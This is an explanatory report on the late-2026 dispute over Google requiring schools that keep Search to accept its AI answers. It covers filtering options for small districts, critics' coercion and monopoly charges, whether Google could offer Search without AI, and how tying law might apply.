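Small districts can get filtering software too. Securly, which sells online safety services, works with more than 26,000 schools, and many of these must be small. If a filter company adds a setting that removes AI Overviews, a district with one administrator can use it just as Los Angeles can. A small district can also try the free "udm=50" rule in Chrome to block AI Mode.

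Keeping up with the places where students can use Gemini is harder. Tammy Wincup, Securly's chief executive, told Jiang that administrators have to play "whack-a-mole" to find them. She has a product to sell, but the Los Angeles experience supports her. The district had a technology department and an organised group of parents checking its work, and it still didn't remove the summaries until November. Small districts may find this even harder, because the person who manages the filter may also have to repair the laptops.

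Large districts also have more bargaining power. Google would notice if Los Angeles dropped its search engine, but probably not if a rural district with 800 students did. A small district's best option is probably to ask its filter company for the block that big districts use, then test it regularly from a student account. The test needs both an ordinary search and a follow-up question, because a filter that removes the summary may leave AI Mode open.

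## The charge that Google is still steering schools toward its AI

From early 2027, a small district with no filter for AI answers will have to accept AI in Google Search or do without Search. Critics say Google's new off switch is therefore a way of pushing AI on schools. They argue that Google could provide Search without AI but has chosen not to, and that most schools will accept the AI because they depend on Search.

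### The critics and Senator Markey's letter

Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission until January 2025, wrote on the day of the announcement that Google "is using its search monopoly to coerce schools into adopting AI" and will "punish those who don't fall in line" (Ortutay (2026), in *Google will cut off search access for students*). New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, whose city had restricted students' use of AI two months earlier, accused Google of "trying to use its monopoly power to force AI into our public schools" (Rogelberg (2026), in *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access*).

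Teachers' unions also objected. Melinda Person, president of New York State United Teachers, said Google had no right to "hold school districts hostage" to get its AI into classrooms, according to *Google clarifies school AI policy, but dispute over student searches remains*. Mills (2026), in *Google Gemini Schools Opt-Out Now Blocks Search Access*, lists the American Federation of Teachers, a national union, among those that reacted.

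On 9 November Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and Alphabet. In a press release carried by Targeted News Service, Markey demanded that Google reverse the policy. CBS News' *Google faces mounting backlash for controversial AI school policy* (2026) reports his complaint that Google has put schools in an "impossible position".

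Markey asked whether Google would let schools switch off AI features and chatbots without losing Search, according to EconoTimes' *Markey Asks Alphabet to Keep Google Search Separate From School AI Controls* (2026). He also asked to see any studies of whether Google's AI tools are safe and how they affect students' mental health. That request could be useful even if the policy stays the same, because Google publishes no safety results for children by age group.

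Some versions of the complaint are overstated. CBS News wrongly describes the policy as blocking Search for student accounts that don't also provide apps such as Google Classroom. Protesters gathered near a Google office in Chicago on 11 November, and a photo caption in Education Week's *Google Faces Lawsuit From Parents Over AI in Schools* (2026) describes their target as a policy that required schools to enable Gemini as well as AI Overviews. Google's reply that each service has its own switch answers that complaint well, but it doesn't help a school that objects to the AI inside Search.

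### Could schools use another search engine?

Google is "by far the dominant provider" of education technology in American schools, according to Ortutay, and 150 million students and teachers worldwide use Google Classroom. Chromebooks made up more than half of the devices going to classrooms by 2017, Rogelberg reports. The business journalist Dan Primack, quoted by Tsai, called the new policy "tech capture" because it came after many schools had committed to Chromebooks and Classroom.

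These figures describe laptops and classroom software, though, and a school can keep both while its students use another search engine. Josh Golin, who directs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, urged schools to turn off Google's AI and its search engine, find alternatives that protect privacy better, and teach students "more substantive research beyond search and click". EconoTimes reports that on the day Google announced its plan, DuckDuckGo's chief executive, Gabriel Weinberg, offered to help educators set up his company's smaller search engine, which lets users turn off its AI answers.

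So schools could manage without Google Search, though small districts would find it harder to switch. Los Angeles officials say they could change the default search engine overnight. In a small district, one administrator might have to check a replacement's privacy terms and AI features, block the old search page and explain the change to teachers in the middle of a school year. Many small districts would probably accept the AI to avoid that work, and the critics' argument requires only this weaker kind of dependence.

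### Can Google separate Search from its AI?

Google's main defence is that "Search and AI are deeply integrated". EconoTimes reports that an Alphabet spokesperson told CBS the company cannot provide Search to schools without its AI services. TechRadar's *‘Search and AI are deeply integrated’* notes that Google told its 2026 developer conference that "Google Search is now AI Search", but doubts that a switch to show or hide AI Overviews would be so difficult. Ross points out that integration explains why Google bundles the two but doesn't prove that it couldn't offer search without generative AI.

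Part of the disagreement comes from the word "AI". Markey and the school districts want to remove the AI that writes answers and holds conversations. They aren't asking Google to remove the machine learning it has used for about a decade to interpret searches and rank web pages. Removing that would be hard and would make the results worse.

A commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, quoted by Tsai, made a similar complaint about Gmail. The commenter said users can't turn off its generative AI without also losing features that predate large language models, such as automatic inbox sorting.

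There is good evidence that Google can leave the written answers out:

- Google's own "Web" filter, introduced in May 2024, shows plain links without an AI Overview.
- Google's systems add AI Overviews only to searches where they expect one to help, so the results page also works without them.
- Google's gradual release of AI Overviews and AI Mode showed that it could switch them on or off by age, country and type of account.
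- In the planned Guided Learning version of Search, Ross says, the teaching mode replaces open-ended chat. If so, Google already intends to take ordinary AI Mode away from some students.

The Web filter is the most telling of these because Google built it and runs it on the same search engine. The filter has its own marker in the web address, "udm=14", just as AI Mode has "udm=50". An administrator can set Chrome's address bar to add "udm=14" to every search, which gives students plain links by default. A student can still click back to the full results page or to AI Mode, so this wouldn't have kept a determined user away from the chatbot. Google controls the page and could remove those buttons for school accounts.

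A version for schools would still cost Google money, because it would have to maintain it, test it whenever the main page changed and answer schools' questions about it. The restrictions by age and account also date from 2024 and 2025, and Google may have rebuilt more of Search around AI since then. Jose Antonio Bowen, a consultant on classroom technology, told Rogelberg that combining AI with other products was "surely reducing internal costs". Saving money is an ordinary business reason for selling everyone the same version, but a much weaker one than being unable to make another. On the public evidence, Google could build a Search without AI but doesn't offer one.

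Google has been more flexible with publishers. In March 2026 it said it was developing controls that would let websites opt out of its generative AI features in Search, in response to concerns from Britain's competition regulator (Reuters' *Google developing options to allow AI opt-out in search* (2026)). These controls wouldn't give users a results page without AI, but they suggest that Google will change how AI works in Search when a regulator presses it.

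Publishers have a complaint much like the schools'. Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* describes their fear of losing more visitors if they opt out. One large publisher, People Inc., lost 800 million visits from Google between early 2024 and early 2026.

### Does the plan give schools "more choice, not less"?

Rogelberg reports that Google used that phrase in the social media post clarifying its plan. The phrase is accurate compared with what Emma's school had in 2025–26, because schools will at least get an off switch for Search that is meant to work.

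The technology writer Al Landes, also quoted by Tsai, says the policy "eliminates" the ability to restrict AI while keeping Google Search, which New York and Los Angeles relied on. That is too strong, because Google never offered schools Search without AI. Los Angeles used outside software to restrict the AI, and nothing Google has announced would stop the district from turning Search on and continuing to filter it.

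But the number of settings is a poor measure of choice if the one a school wants is missing. To block the summary at the top of the page, a school must also give up the links underneath, which hardly anyone objects to. Guided Learning doesn't solve this for a school that has banned generative AI, because it is also generative AI. It is a better compromise for a school mainly worried about cheating.

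The new default also puts a new pressure on schools, because someone at the school will have to agree to the AI. In New York, that could mean turning it on for seventh graders whom the city's own policy protects from it. Every teacher will immediately notice the drawbacks of refusing, while the harm from accepting may affect a few children and take months to appear. Ross argues that the policy increases pressure on schools whatever Google intended, which is the most defensible form of the charge.

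"Coerce" is a stronger word, and it doesn't fit Los Angeles very well, because the district has a working filter and says it is willing to change search engines. It comes closer to describing a district without the staff to switch or a filter that removes the AI.

Google's motive is harder to establish. In an internal presentation from November 2020, the company said of introducing students to its products, "You get that loyalty early, and potentially for life." A Google spokesperson later said the documents "mischaracterized our work", according to Rogelberg. Golin now accuses Google of seeking that kind of brand loyalty. The slide shows that at least some people at Google saw students as future customers, but it predates AI Overviews and doesn't show why Google bundled them with Search six years later.

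### Schools that choose Google's AI

Some education authorities want more of this technology. The Utah State Board of Education agreed to make Gemini for Education available at no cost to every K–12 school in the state from the 2026–27 school year. Google's *Utah State brings Gemini for Education to all K-12 schools* says the deal covers more than 708,000 students and educators and includes training. Google argues that its AI saves teachers time and helps them give more individual instruction.

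The American Federation of Teachers isn't against AI in schools either. In July 2025 it announced a $23 million academy to train teachers to use AI, with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Those companies compete with Google, so the union isn't neutral, but its position is coherent. It wants teachers to decide how to use AI in their own classrooms.

Bowen is more cautious. He says learning requires hard work, which AI can undermine, so many teachers are encouraged to use it sparingly, for example to plan lessons. He says having students look things up with AI, as they do with AI in Search, is the wrong place to start.

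Utah's example also weakens the case for bundling AI with Search. If a whole state will adopt Gemini when Google offers it openly, with training, Google doesn't need the bundle to reach schools that want its AI, so the bundle mainly affects schools that would otherwise refuse it.

### Khan's antitrust argument

Khan charges that Google has a monopoly in search and is using it to spread its AI. A court has already agreed about the monopoly. In August 2024, in a case brought by the Justice Department and a group of states, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search, where it handled almost 90% of American searches. Google had done so largely by paying companies such as Apple to make it the default search engine.

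The government then asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser immediately, and its Android operating system if competition hadn't recovered after five years, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). In September 2025 he refused to break up the company, but he banned exclusive distribution deals and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. The leaders of the Monopoly Busters Caucus, a group of House Democrats, complained that the ruling "allows Google to stay a monopoly".

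Mehta's order, among other things, bars Google from making phone manufacturers install the Gemini app to get Google's app store. He was evidently concerned that Google could use its older products to gain an advantage in AI. But the order deals with companies that distribute Google's products, and it doesn't address whether Google may put AI inside Search or offer schools only that version. Khan's second point would therefore need a new case or ruling.

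### What a tying claim would have to prove

The obvious legal theory is *tying*, which means selling one product only to customers who also take another. American courts generally require a plaintiff to prove four things.

| What the plaintiff must show | Evidence for it | Google's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Search and AI answers are separate products | Districts remove the AI and keep the results; Google runs a Web filter | AI answers are an improvement to Search, like maps or fact boxes |
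| Google makes schools take the AI to get Search | Google offers schools no AI-free setting | Schools can use another search engine |
| Google has market power in search | The 2024 monopoly ruling | That ruling did not examine schools as a separate market |
| The tie affects a substantial amount of business in AI | Google serves millions of students | Schools pay nothing extra and can still use other companies' AI |

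Google's integration defence may matter less in court than it does in public. In *Jefferson Parish v. Hyde* (1984), the Supreme Court said that whether two things are separate products depends on customer demand, not on how closely they work together. A court would ask whether enough customers want a search engine without AI answers to make it sensible to supply one. The efforts in Los Angeles, Chicago and Fairfax County to remove the AI would be useful evidence of that demand.

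The same decision creates a serious problem for the critics. Tying law protects competition between sellers, and the Court reasoned that no competing seller loses a sale when a customer has to take something it wouldn't have bought from anyone. A district that rejects *all* generative AI wouldn't have bought a chatbot from OpenAI or Microsoft either, so it may have the weakest tying claim even though its moral objection to the bundle is the strongest. A district that wanted Google's search results and another company's AI tutor would make a better plaintiff, if it could show that the AI in Search had displaced the tutor.

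A judge might also treat Google more leniently because the products involved are software. In the Microsoft case of 2001, a federal appeals court said judges should weigh the benefits of adding a browser to Windows against the harm to competition, instead of automatically ruling the combination illegal. Google would argue that AI answers help students find information faster, and the plaintiff would have to show that the harm to competition was greater than that benefit.

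Another part of the Microsoft ruling is more promising for Google's critics. The court found that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly in several ways, including by leaving its browser out of the Windows tool for removing programs. Microsoft gave no good reason for this. A missing off switch can therefore be evidence against a monopolist even if a tying claim fails. The plaintiff would have to show that the missing switch protected Google's position in search, perhaps by keeping students from getting used to rival chatbots. Google might also have better reasons than Microsoft did.

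Google has lost tying cases before. In December 2023 a jury found that it had unlawfully tied its Android app store to its payment system, and in April 2025 a federal judge ruled that it had illegally tied two of its advertising products together. Neither case establishes how a court would treat AI in Search.

### Official action by early December 2026

On 1 December, nearly 40 members of Congress, led by Democrats Becca Balint, Greg Casar and Pramila Jayapal, asked the Justice Department and the FTC to investigate Google. In their letter, quoted in Townhall's *Dem Lawmakers Accuse Google of Strong-Arming Schools and Demand a Federal Investigation* (2026), they ask whether Google is exploiting its search monopoly to "entrench its AI products" and to protect that monopoly from competition. This is closer to the argument that succeeded against Microsoft than to a simple tying claim.

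Common Dreams' *Dems Call for DOJ Probe of Google Effort* (2026) also reports the request. The lawmakers want the FTC to look for unfair or deceptive practices and violations of students' privacy. An FTC case may be easier because the agency can act against deceptive practices without proving that a company has a monopoly.

The three leaders wrote separately to Pichai, asking Google to "allow students access to search without requiring AI capability". They also asked what data its education tools collect and how it protects students from emotional dependence on AI, which is close to what Emma's parents allege. In New York, council member Shekar Krishnan said he and council speaker Julie Menin had also written to Google and would hold an oversight hearing.

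These are requests, and neither federal agency had publicly announced an investigation into the policy by early December. Press reports mention no bill in Congress that would require an AI-free search option for schools. But Democrats won the Senate in November, so from January they will control its committees, which can order companies to hand over documents. The parents behind the Texas class action have gone to court instead.

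Google has clarified its policy but not changed it. On 1 December, almost a month after the announcement, Merod reported that opposition was growing among district leaders and policymakers. Google still has time to add an AI-free option before it releases the controls, and it could easily announce one with the further details it has promised schools.
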